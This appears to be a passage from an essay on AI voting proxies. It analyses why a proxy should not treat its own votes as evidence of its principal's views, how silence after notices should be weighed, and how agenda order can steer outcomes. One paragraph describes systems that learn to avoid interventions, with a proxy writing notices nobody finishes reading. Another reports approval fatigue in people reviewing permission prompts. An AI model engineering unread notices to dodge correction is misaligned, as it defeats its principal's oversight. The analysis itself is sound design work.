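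Ortega and colleagues show how the error develops over time in a gambling problem with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model learns from an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time, then plays 20 rounds without being told which arm is best. In two of the three runs where the model treated its past pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five rewards. In all three runs where it treated its past pulls as interventions, it tried several arms first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind illustrate the error but are too few to measure how often it happens. The model also saw whether each pull won a reward, while a voting proxy that hears nothing from its principal has no such feedback to correct a wrong belief.

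Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when outside observations reveal most of the hidden information. A principal who has written pages about surveillance would lose little if her proxy also learned from its own votes. The harm falls mostly on people who have said little, for whom a proxy also has to guess more often.

Whether a vote is evidence of the principal's views also depends on what the vote causes. If choosing a box placed the prize in it, the choice would be good evidence of where the prize is. Similarly, if people tended to adopt their proxies' positions, a proxy's vote would be some evidence of what its principal thinks now, but only because the vote had changed her mind.

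### What later work adds

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data of the same kind won't solve the problem, since even a perfect predictor of the expert has it. But they found a kind of training that reduces it.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which an expert opens a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change at random. The expert knows the code and never flips a switch wrongly, so the model learns that any switch someone has flipped is now correct. When it plays by itself, it has to guess the five switches that change, and it then predicts that the lock will open. The gap between this prediction and the truth was 1.39, where 0 means no gap. They then trained the model further on its own attempts, marking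 each one a failure if the lock had stayed shut, and the gap fell to 0.18. The model became better at predicting whether a guess had worked, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The improvement came from the marks, so it doesn't show that a proxy can learn from its own unmarked votes. After the proxy votes yes on the buses, nothing happens that shows whether the resident would have voted yes herself. The equivalent of checking the padlock would be to ask her. If an engineer instead adds the vote to the training data as a correct answer, the mark is just the proxy's guess. Ortega and colleagues warn about a version of this problem in which a language model's text ends up in the data for its next round of training and confirms the biases it already had.

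More recent papers treat the error as one case of a hidden common cause. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes it using two distributions, one for what happens when the expert acts and one for what happens when the imitator does, which can differ widely if the expert saw something the imitator cannot. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) group Ortega and colleagues' boxes with a well-known mistake in self-driving cars. A hazard makes the driver brake, braking turns on a dashboard light, and the imitator learns to brake when the light is on. Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that their problem is unrelated to one called observational confounding, so the classification isn't settled, but the advice for a proxy is the same either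 way.

### How voting histories teach the error

Suppose an engineer trains a proxy on thousands of people's voting histories to predict each vote from the votes before it. Because people are fairly consistent, the model learns to rely on those earlier votes. The person cast all of them in the training data, but once the proxy is in use, it has cast many of them itself, and the input doesn't show which ones.

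Researchers who train robots and cars by imitation call a closely related failure the *copycat problem*. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes, keeps braking, and accelerates when the light turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the moment the light changes. It scores well on recordings of human driving but never sets off when it drives the car itself.

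Wen and colleagues expect the problem whenever an expert's successive actions are similar and the imitator can infer the expert's last action. They tested this on six simulated robots. For each robot, they trained a second model to predict the next action from only the previous nine. In all six cases, it predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, its error on the imitator was about 1/38 of its error on the expert. Imitators whose actions were easier to predict this way tended to perform worse, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

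A voting proxy easily meets both conditions, since people's votes on related measures are correlated and the proxy's record contains the earlier votes. The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers would hide some of each person's real votes and have the model predict them from the rest, and relying on earlier votes helps in that test because those votes are the person's own. Wen and colleagues cite several driving studies in which a longer history improved predictions of recorded driving but made the actual driving worse.

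The remedies from robotics don't suit voting proxies well. Wen and colleagues train their model to discard what it knows about the last action, except where that also bears on the next one. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler remedy that hides a car's past positions in half of the training examples. Both remedies make the model rely less on past actions in general. A voting proxy trained this way would make less use of the votes its principal cast in person, which are among the best evidence it has.

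Removing only the proxy-cast votes from the input means that every earlier vote the model sees is the person's own, as in training. The model then doesn't need to be trained to treat its own votes correctly. Ortega and colleagues can train a model to treat its own actions correctly if an expert is present to show what the expert would have done after each one, but they don't know how to do it from recordings alone, and voting histories are recordings.

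Some mismatch remains because people probably vote in person on the measures they care about most, which makes the votes left in the input an unusual selection. Deleting log entries may also not be enough. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), imitators often reconstruct past actions from other data, even when those actions are left out of their input. A proxy could do the same from the notices it sent its principal, or from a note in its memory that she "supports transport spending", if an earlier version wrote that note after the bus vote.

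### The gas gauge

Philosophers who study knowledge discuss a similar problem called *bootstrapping*. In the standard example, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and then counts this as a case where the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but philosophers disagree about which step went wrong.

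Jonathan Weisberg's answer, in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010), is a principle he calls No Feedback. Roughly, a conclusion drawn from some premises can't support a further claim more strongly than the premises already did. For a proxy, the premises are the principal's statements, the first conclusion is that she would accept station cameras, and the further claim is that she tolerates surveillance. Her statements give that claim a probability of 0.4. Reasoning from the proxy's vote raised it to 0.55, which No Feedback forbids.

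The principle is disputed. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) call a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning "both unwarranted and unwelcome", and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to handle the bad cases. But a proxy that learns from its own votes would be hard to defend even under a modest restriction. One natural restriction is that a test of a claim must be able to count against it. The vote on station cameras couldn't count against the claim that she tolerates surveillance, because the proxy would have voted yes whichever type she was.

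The probability argument doesn't depend on No Feedback, so the dispute doesn't affect it. Weisberg's principle is still useful for systems that don't keep explicit probabilities. A language model may store its description of the principal as a few sentences, with no P(A) for an engineer to inspect. The engineer can still check what each sentence is based on and delete those based on the proxy's votes.

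### Why the order stops mattering

Let *S* be the principal's own statements, and suppose she adds nothing while the votes take place. Under the statements-only rule, the proxy's vote on a measure *m* is some function *f*(*S*, *m*) with no other inputs. The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever *m* comes up, the proxy computes *f*(*S*, *m*).
2. Neither *S* nor *m* depends on which measures came before.
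3. So the vote on *m* is the same in every order, and this holds for every measure.

If the proxy draws its votes at random, *f* gives a probability instead of a vote. As long as the proxy makes a separate draw for each measure, the order of the measures doesn't change the probability of any set of votes. The proof also covers measures that an agenda setter adds. A series of mild camera measures would no longer make the proxy more likely to accept face matching, because its vote on face matching doesn't depend on them.

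The proof does not show that *f* is accurate, since a proxy that misreads *S* will cast the same wrong vote in every order. The proof fails if *f* has a hidden input, such as a conversation that still contains the previous measure or a profile that the proxy edits after each vote.

Timing can still matter when the principal speaks or votes in person partway through, because *S* then grows. An agenda setter who expects her to read a critical report about face matching next month could hold the vote this month, so that the proxy votes without knowing her new opinion. The order here affects the proxy's vote through what she has said and when she said it, and it could affect a human proxy in the same way.

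Linked preferences, like those in the swimming-pool example, are another exception. The proxy then needs to know what has already been decided (call it *w*), so its vote is *f*(*S*, *m*, *w*), and the order of votes can change *w*. The principal would face the same effect if she voted in person.

### Tagging records and starting afresh

In practice, the rule comes down to keeping track of where each piece of information came from:

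1. Store every entry with a tag for its source: a statement, an instruction, a correction, a vote in person, or a proxy-cast vote. Derived notes carry the tags of everything they draw on.
2. Before each vote, discard the current profile and build a new one from the entries that came from the principal.
3. Predict her vote on the measure from that profile alone, in a fresh session.
4. Cast the vote and log it as proxy-cast.

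Exact Bayesian arithmetic gives the same result whether the profile is rebuilt from scratch or new statements are added to a running total. But a language model that keeps rewriting a summary can carry a guess forward long after its source is forgotten. Rebuilding the profile removes the guess. For the same reason, leaving proxy-cast votes out of the prompt is safer than including them with a warning to ignore them. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's own action and the same action by somebody else as two entirely different symbols, and the tags do this for votes.

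Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build the same idea into a mathematical design. Their imitator holds many candidate models of the person it imitates, and its history records whether the person or the imitator chose each action. It judges each candidate by multiplying the probabilities that candidate gave to the person's actions, leaving out the imitator's own actions. Those actions stay in the history, so a candidate can still represent how the person would act after them.

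Their imitator also asks for help when its candidates disagree. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. In the surveillance example, type A accepts face matching at stations with probability 0.8 and type B with 0.2. The lowest probability is 0.2 for both yes and no, so the proxy would ask its principal 60% of the time.

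The questions become rarer as the answers come in. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency's assistant that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which would have called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the assistant asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. The mathematical guarantees assume that one of the candidate descriptions of the person is correct and that the person always answers. The second assumption is awkward for a voting proxy, because many people would appoint one to avoid such questions.

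### A simulation with absent voters

If only the principal's own statements count, the proxy has less to learn from. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation that gives some idea of how much this matters, although it was designed to test whether software delegates can stand in for absent voters. In *perpetual voting*, the same people make a long series of decisions under a voting rule meant to be fair over the whole series. Most such rules need everyone to vote every time.

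In each of 50 rounds, 20 simulated voters choose among five options, and each voter approves about two. Every option has scores on five features, such as cost or feasibility. A voter gives each feature a weight and approves an option when the weighted total, plus a little noise, is above a threshold. Fourteen voters belong to a majority with similar weights and six to a minority. When a voter is absent, a delegate estimates that voter's weights and threshold from earlier approvals, using logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers), and uses them to decide which options to approve. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over 100 simulations.

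Their measures included the longest run of rounds in which a voter got nothing they approved of, and how unequally influence was spread. With delegates, both stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time. When absent voters were instead counted as approving nothing, both worsened faster, especially under two of the rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. The delegates also did worse once voters almost never voted, because the delegates then had too few votes to learn from.

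The study by Shah and colleagues bears on the statements-only rule only if the delegates learned solely from their principals' own votes. Shah and colleagues never quite say so, but they describe the training data as observed approvals and state that absence reduces the amount of it. That would make little sense if the data included a delegate's own approvals, since these would fill every gap, so they were probably excluded. The study had no version that included them, so it can't show how the rule compares with self-updating.

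The simulation by Shah and colleagues suggests that a proxy can cope with many gaps in its principal's record under favourable conditions. A voter who is absent half the time still votes in about 25 rounds, which provides 125 decisions on whether to approve an option. The proxy uses these to estimate five weights and a threshold. At 90% absence, only about 25 decisions remain. A real principal may supply fewer than that, on measures that don't reduce to five known features. The simulated voters also never change their minds, and they actually decide by adding up weighted scores. Shah and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications.

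### When the voting rule remembers

Even if the proxy ignores its earlier votes when inferring what the principal wants, those votes may still affect how much influence the principal has later. The perpetual rules in the simulation give less influence to people who have often got their way, and they count a delegate's approvals as the voter's own.

Perpetual Consensus shows how strong this can be. Each voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after every round. Those who approved the winner also lose a total weight equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. If 10 of 20 voters approve the winner in the first round, each of them loses 2 and gains 1, so their weight drops to 0. The rule counts only voters with a positive weight, so these ten have no say in the next round, when the other ten have a weight of 2 each.

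An agenda setter could use this by scheduling a trivial decision that ten opponents of face matching will probably win, then holding the vote on face matching right afterwards. This would work even if every proxy followed the statements-only rule perfectly, and it also works on people who vote in person. A person with a proxy has the additional risk that her proxy wrongly approves an option. If that option wins, the voting rule records her as satisfied, so she has less influence on the next decision even though she didn't want the result.

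## The view that uncorrected votes are evidence

The proxy learns nothing new about its principal from a vote it chose itself, but it might learn something from her reaction to that vote. Suppose it notifies her that it voted yes on the bus levy, and she reads the message but doesn't answer. Someone who hated the levy would be more likely to complain than someone who liked it, so her silence makes it a little more likely that she liked it.

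The uncorrected-votes rule relies on this difference. Under the causal argument against self-updating, a proxy can still learn from the principal's reply to a vote. Silence is one possible reply, so the rule is compatible with that argument.

A proxy that learns from corrections also has a reason to learn from the absence of one. In the surveillance example, P(A) starts at 0.4 and the proxy votes yes on M1, the station cameras. Suppose the principal corrects 81% of wrong votes. A correction on M1 lowers P(A) to 0.12. If P(A) stayed at 0.4 when no correction came, it could only fall, and its average over the two cases would be 0.32 before the principal had revealed anything. Bayes' rule avoids this by raising P(A) whenever a correction could have come and didn't.

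### Silence in agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, and American courts have long had to decide what a principal's silence means. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law that courts often follow, says that an agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. One of its comments comes very close to the uncorrected-votes rule. DeMott, in *Ratification*, quotes it: in judging whether the agent's belief was reasonable, it is relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and acquiesced in them. (DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar who drafts it.)

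An agent can't create authority alone. The Washington Supreme Court (1957), in a dispute over guardianship bonds, held that an agent cannot enlarge his actual authority by his own assertions. The New York State Bar Association (2020) gives the same rule for *apparent authority*, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that the agent may act. A decision in the Caselaw Access Project, an archive of American cases, adds that an agent's own acts cannot enlarge his actual authority without some assent or acquiescence. None of these sources discusses voting proxies, but applied to one, the rule means that the bus vote shows nothing about the resident by itself, though it may when combined with her informed silence.

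The law requires more than silence to bind someone. *Ratification* is a principal's later approval of something the agent had no authority to do. DeMott explains that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to that particular act. A principal who learns of the act and merely says nothing has not consented. A court may infer consent if the silence is combined with something else, such as past dealings that give it meaning or a benefit that the principal keeps. The Texas courts look for conduct that shows an intent to approve the act or is inconsistent with rejecting it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* (2025), for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision".

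A proxy doesn't bind anybody by adjusting a probability, so the comment about past acquiescence fits this case better than the law of ratification does. Some of the legal force of silence also comes from fairness to outsiders who relied on it. No outsider relies on a proxy's private estimate of what its principal wants, so the principal's silence matters to the proxy only as evidence.

The ratification cases still show how conduct can mislead. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but the court would not accept that without looking further at the facts. The client had an obvious reason to take the money whether or not he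 approved of the deal. Similarly, a resident who rides the new buses has not endorsed the levy by doing so, because she pays for them either way.

The requirement to know the material facts is also harder for a proxy to meet than it first appears. In *King v. Rea*, published by vLex, the court said that a party must have fully understood the circumstances before anyone can infer anything from his silence. The resident may know how her proxy voted on the buses without knowing that it will take her silence to mean that she puts transport above taxes. She might let the bus vote pass and still object strongly to that conclusion. A notice that states the conclusion and lists the later votes it could affect gives her a fair chance to object.

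### Robots that learn when nobody steps in

Researchers in robotics have turned the same idea into mathematics. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that a person can switch off. If the person is rational, a decision to leave the robot running indicates that its action has positive value for them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat doing nothing as a choice between two options, with the probability

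P(do nothing) = exp(β × *r*₁) / (exp(β × *r*₁) + exp(β × *r*₀))

Here *r*₁ is how much the person values what the robot will do if left alone, *r*₀ is how much they value stopping it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. When β is 0, the person does nothing half the time whatever the robot is doing, so inaction carries no information. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot that assumes the wrong set of options may draw worse conclusions. This is a serious risk for a voting proxy, because a principal who never saw the notice made no choice.

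Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Learning from Interventions*. While the human expert leaves the car alone, their system labels the car's actions "good enough". When the expert takes over, it labels the actions just before the takeover as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. But Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert takes over as soon as the car leaves the acceptable region, which a driver watching the road can do. A principal who goes through her notices on Sunday evenings can't respond to a bad vote that quickly.

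In Korkmaz and Bıyık's (2025) model, *MILE*, people intervene when their own action would be better than what they expect from the robot by more than a margin, which grows with the effort of stepping in. They tested the model on ten people supervising a robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. It predicted interventions better than a neural network did, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in.

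In the surveillance example, their model implies that opponents of surveillance are least likely to bother objecting to the agenda setter's mild opening measures, because they probably mind those measures least. The silence that the agenda setter most needs is therefore easy to get and is weak evidence of the principal's views.

People may also wait before they object. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. People took over when the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed, even though its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. If principals behave this way, they will let one or two bad votes pass and object only after several, so their silence after a single vote is only weak evidence that they approve of it. A study of eight people supervising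 a robot is thin evidence about voters, but the pattern is plausible for anyone who supervises something without paying full attention.

Silence sometimes means disapproval, as when a dog trainer rewards good behaviour with treats and ignores the rest, expecting the dog to learn from the missing treat. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people online to train a virtual agent. The trainers usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. They usually responded to wrong actions and ignored correct ones in only six. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and rarely responded at all in three.

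These trainers were trying to teach, and a proxy's notice with only a button for objections would presumably push people towards the rare pattern. The study still gives a useful condition, which is that silence supports a vote only if the principal is more likely to correct a wrong vote than to confirm a right one. If she often writes back to praise votes she likes, her silence after the bus vote may be evidence against that vote.

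A proxy can also go wrong if it treats silence as a goal rather than as evidence. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft with a supervisor who stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A system that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed in the air and never landed. Similarly, a proxy that engineers reward for drawing no objections could learn to write notices that nobody finishes reading. Pronovost and colleagues got better results by starting from an existing policy and using interventions to adjust it. The closest equivalent for a proxy is to start from the principal's own statements and adjust only slightly in response to silence.

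### How much silence is worth

Suppose the principal reads a share *a* of her notices and corrects a share *c* of the wrong votes she reads about. To keep the sums simple, assume that she never objects to a vote she agrees with and never writes to praise one. After a right vote, she is then certain to be silent. After a wrong vote, she corrects with probability *a* × *c*, so

P(silence | wrong vote) = 1 − *ac*

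This is a special case of Loftin and colleagues' model, which also allows for praise and for mistakes by the trainer. Only the product *ac* matters, so silence from someone who reads every notice but corrects only one wrong vote in twenty is as strong as evidence as silence from someone who reads one notice in twenty and corrects every wrong vote they see.

On M1, the proxy votes yes. That vote is wrong for a type A principal with probability 0.1 and for a type B principal with probability 0.5, which gives

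P(silence | A) = 1 − 0.1*ac*

P(silence | B) = 1 − 0.5*ac*

The proxy multiplies the odds of type A by the first probability divided by the second. For several levels of attention, the table shows the result and the proxy's next vote on face matching at stations (M2).

| *a* | *c* | *ac* | P(A) after silence on M1 | Prediction for M2 | Vote on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.443 | no |
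| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.456 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.456 | 0.474 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.507 | 0.504 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.527 | yes |

If a principal reads a tenth of her notices and corrects half of the wrong votes she finds there, her silence is very weak evidence, moving P(A) only from 0.400 to 0.405. If she reads every notice and corrects every wrong vote, her silence multiplies the odds of A by 1.8, exactly as if she had voted yes in person. The self-updating proxy uses the 1.8 multiplier for every principal.

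The vote on M2 changes when the odds of type A exceed 1. They start at 0.67, so silence has to multiply them by 1.5. Solving (1 − 0.1*ac*) / (1 − 0.5*ac*) = 1.5 gives *ac* = 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77. Even a principal who reads every notice would have to correct more than three-quarters of the wrong votes.

Above that level, the order of measures still matters. With *a* = *c* = 0.9 and the order M1, M2, M3, a second silence after M2 raises P(A) to 0.71, and the proxy then votes yes on city-wide face matching (M3) too. It votes no if M3 comes first. An agenda setter who wants M3 therefore still has reason to start with the cameras.

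But the plan now works only if the principal stays silent after both M1 and M2. A type B principal does so with probability 0.595 after M1 and 0.352 after M2, so the proxy reaches a yes on M3 for only 21% of such principals, whereas the self-updating proxy did so for all of them. The proxy's prediction is also well calibrated, provided that its values for *a* and *c* are right. After two silences it gives M3 a 53% chance of her support, and 53% of the principals who were silent twice would vote yes. Silence from an attentive principal is real evidence, and the order of votes matters here for the same reason it matters when a principal speaks up between two votes.

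### Notices that people don't read

The best figures on how attentive people are in practice come from software, where programming assistants ask users to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

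If we use 0.136 for *ac*, silence after M1 raises P(A) to 0.414, well below what M2 requires. The comparison is rough, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers had to click something, while a principal can ignore a notice, which suggests that the figure for voting would be lower. But the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people might watch their own votes more carefully, which would raise the figure. Even with these corrections, it seems unlikely to be anywhere near 0.77.

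The testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agenda setter could exploit it by placing M1 at the end of a long ballot or scheduling it for August, when the principal is away.

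Suppose the proxy assumes that *a* = *c* = 0.9, based on the principal's usual habits, but she reads only a tenth of her notices while travelling. A type B principal is then silent after M1 95% of the time instead of 60%. Because the proxy overestimates her attention, it still raises P(A) to 0.507 and votes yes on M2. It should have raised P(A) only to 0.409. A proxy that knew she was away would learn almost nothing from her silence, so the agenda setter would gain almost nothing from it either.

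So the proxy can guard against bad timing by estimating *a* separately for each notice. The simplest way is to give no weight to silence about a notice she hasn't opened. She may open a notice without reading it, so *c* still has to be high. *c* probably also differs between measures, and a proxy that used one value of *ac* for a dull budget item and a controversial policing measure would misjudge both. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots, whose answers differ in how likely they are to draw any feedback, so a missing reaction doesn't establish what the user thought.

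An engineer can estimate *ac* by asking the principal about a random sample of old votes. If she says ten of them were wrong, and she had corrected one of those ten at the time, *ac* is about 0.1. Her answers are her own statements, so they are better evidence than silence, but the proxy can also use the estimate to decide how to treat the votes she wasn't asked about.

Sending fewer notices might raise *ac*. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that its assistant presents before starting work. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may simply need more changes. Still, people seem more likely to read a short list of the month's important votes carefully than fifty separate messages.

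### Many silences in a row

An agenda setter might try to make up for weak evidence by holding many votes. With *ac* at 0.05, each silence after a measure like M1 multiplies the odds by only 1.02. Twenty such silences multiply them by 1.501, just enough for the proxy to approve M2. A city that voted on cameras one station at a time could reach twenty within a year or two.

This calculation treats each silence as a fresh piece of evidence, which is usually wrong. A principal who ignored the first nineteen notices will probably ignore the next one. Suppose that, with probability *a*, she reads all her notices, and otherwise she reads none. A type B principal is then silent throughout with a probability of at least 1 − *a*, because she may be someone who never looks. No type can be silent with a probability above 1. However many notices the proxy sends, her silence can therefore never multiply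 the odds by more than

1 / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.1, the limit is 1.11, while M2 needs 1.5. If *c* is 0.5, twenty silences raise P(A) only to 0.41. More generally, no amount of silence can get M2 approved unless the proxy thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she reads the notices at all.

Real people fall between these two models, since most read some notices and skip others. Until the principal has corrected something, though, a proxy has no sign that anyone is reading, so it should lean towards the all-or-nothing model.

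### The burden of objecting

People appoint a proxy to save themselves work, but the uncorrected-votes rule seems to add some of that work back. If the proxy treats silence as evidence, a principal has to read her notices and object to votes she disagrees with, or the proxy may misjudge her views, and this would hurt people with little time the most.

The formula addresses part of this complaint. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, people step in less often when doing so is harder, and their inaction is then weaker evidence. A busy person's silence should therefore get a weight close to zero, without her having to object. But this works only if the proxy estimates her own *ac*. If a company applied the average for its most active users, say 0.8, to someone whose own value was 0.05, it would treat her as having approved of things she never saw.

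She can also tell the proxy to infer nothing from her silence. That instruction is one of her own statements, and it puts the proxy back under the statements-only rule. An engineer could make this the default and let attentive principals opt out. The proxy would lose little information, because silence is informative only when a principal reliably corrects wrong votes, and those corrections already provide a good deal of evidence about what she wants.

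## The view that a proxy should stand by its earlier votes

The statements-only rule and the uncorrected-votes rule both concern what a past vote shows about the principal. Another view is that the vote also matters apart from what it shows about the principal. On this view, the proxy should stand by its vote for the buses, even if the resident never heard of it, because the proxy voted in her name and other people may have acted on that vote.

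### The case for consistency

Suppose the bus levy passes for one year and the city signs a five-year contract with a bus company. When the levy comes up for renewal, thousands of proxies read their principals' statements afresh, and enough of the close guesses change to defeat it. The city has to break the contract and pay compensation. All the residents share that cost, although none of them has changed her mind. They would have avoided it if the proxies had stood by their first votes.

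A reversal can also damage the principal's credibility. If a large shareholder backs a company's plan and a year later opposes the plan's next stage for no apparent reason, the managers will probably take her support less seriously.

Courts face the same trade-off when they follow precedent. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, precedent restrains judges and juries who might otherwise follow idiosyncratic preferences, and it lets people predict the consequences of their actions. But it also limits how far courts can adjust to new conditions. It may make new conditions harder to notice too, because judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decisions.

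Both effects would apply to a voting proxy. A language model may interpret the same statements differently on different days, and requiring it to stand by its earlier votes would make it more consistent. But if one of the model's own leanings decided the first vote, the same requirement would carry that leaning into later votes. A proxy that can justify a vote by citing last year's also has less reason to consider what its principal has said since.

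Some reversals are also much more disruptive than others. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that the scope for changing the law depends on how "embedded" an approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. By that measure, a bus levy with contracts and depots behind it is much more embedded than a vote on the name of a bridge. People can also rely only on what they can see, and in a secret ballot they see the result but not the resident's own vote, so her credibility isn't at stake. The argument about credibility is stronger for a shareholder or a DAO delegate who votes in public.

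### List's model of decisions taken in order

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) worked out what happens when earlier decisions bind later ones. In his model, an agent, which may be a person or a group, considers a set of propositions, such as "taxes shall rise", some of which are logically connected.

The agent has an *initial disposition* on each proposition, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. Gold and List (2004) point out in *Framing as Path Dependence* that an agent can therefore have an initial disposition on a question it has never considered. For a voting proxy, the natural equivalent is the vote it would choose in a fresh session without seeing any other measure.

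A *decision path* is the order in which the agent considers the propositions. At each step, it checks the new proposition against everything it has accepted so far:

- If the accepted propositions imply the new one, the agent accepts it. If they imply its negation, the agent accepts the negation. Its initial disposition doesn't matter in either case.
- If they imply neither, the agent follows its initial disposition.

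Under the priority-to-the-past rule, the agent never accepts anything that conflicts with what it accepted before, so its accepted views can never contradict each other. List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the agent follows its disposition on the new proposition and revises its earlier decisions to fit.

He does not recommend priority to the past for every purpose. He finds it most plausible under these conditions:

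- The path reflects how important or how basic the propositions are, rather than when they came up.
- The propositions come up in time in the same order as their importance.
- The law requires decision makers to honour earlier decisions, as with precedent.
- An agent that broke its commitments would lose political credibility.
- Reversing earlier decisions would cost too much.

The order in which a city council schedules votes doesn't show which ones matter most, and no general legal rule makes a voter repeat her earlier votes. The usual reasons that remain for a proxy to stand by its earlier votes are credibility and cost. Both depend on what other people have done in response to a vote, so the proxy can't establish them from its voting record alone.

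List describes a man who finds each of four claims plausible when he considers it alone: young people should be free to plan their lives after school; if they should, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. He concludes that national service is unjustifiable if he starts with the claims about freedom, and justifiable if he starts with the claims about crime. Each inference is valid, but the four claims can't all be true.

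### A government that votes on spending and tax

In List's second example, which he adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, everyone is consistent. A three-member government votes on whether to raise spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. The members all agree that the government can afford any two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

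| | Education | Health care | Defence | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

Suppose the tax rise comes up first, in January, and the government unanimously rejects it. The government then approves more money for education in February and more for health care in March. In April a majority wants more for defence too, but this would require the tax rise that the government has already ruled out. Under the priority-to-the-past rule, the government rejects the defence increase.

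If the tax rise comes last, the government approves all three spending increases by two votes to one. It then has to accept a tax rise that every member opposes. The members' views and the government's rule are the same in both cases, so only the order explains the difference.

In every order of the four votes, the last measure is decided against the majority, because any three of the majority verdicts rule out the fourth. The tax rise comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, and it passes in those six. In the other 18, the tax rise fails, and so does the spending increase that comes last.

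### When the order can produce opposite results

List's main theorem covers any agent that follows the rule, whether a person or a group. Two decision paths can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if the agent's initial dispositions are jointly inconsistent with respect to it. Dispositions are inconsistent in this sense when one consistent set of propositions the agent is disposed to accept implies the proposition and another implies its negation.

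Suppose one consistent set of the agent's dispositions implies a proposition and another implies its negation. If an agenda setter puts the first set at the start of the path, the agent has to accept the proposition, and if the second set comes first, the agent has to reject it. Conversely, if an agent accepts a proposition on one path and its negation on another, a consistent set of its dispositions must imply each of them, so the dispositions can't all be true together. In the government example, the three spending majorities and the agreed budget limit imply a tax rise, while the unanimous vote against a tax rise by itself implies the opposite.

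Order can have a milder effect when the dispositions are consistent but incomplete. Suppose someone is disposed to accept "taxes are too high" and "if taxes are too high, the levy should go", but has no disposition on the levy itself. She reaches no verdict on the levy if it comes up first, but accepts that it should go if it comes up last. List calls this weak path dependence. In strong path dependence, different orders lead to contradictory verdicts.

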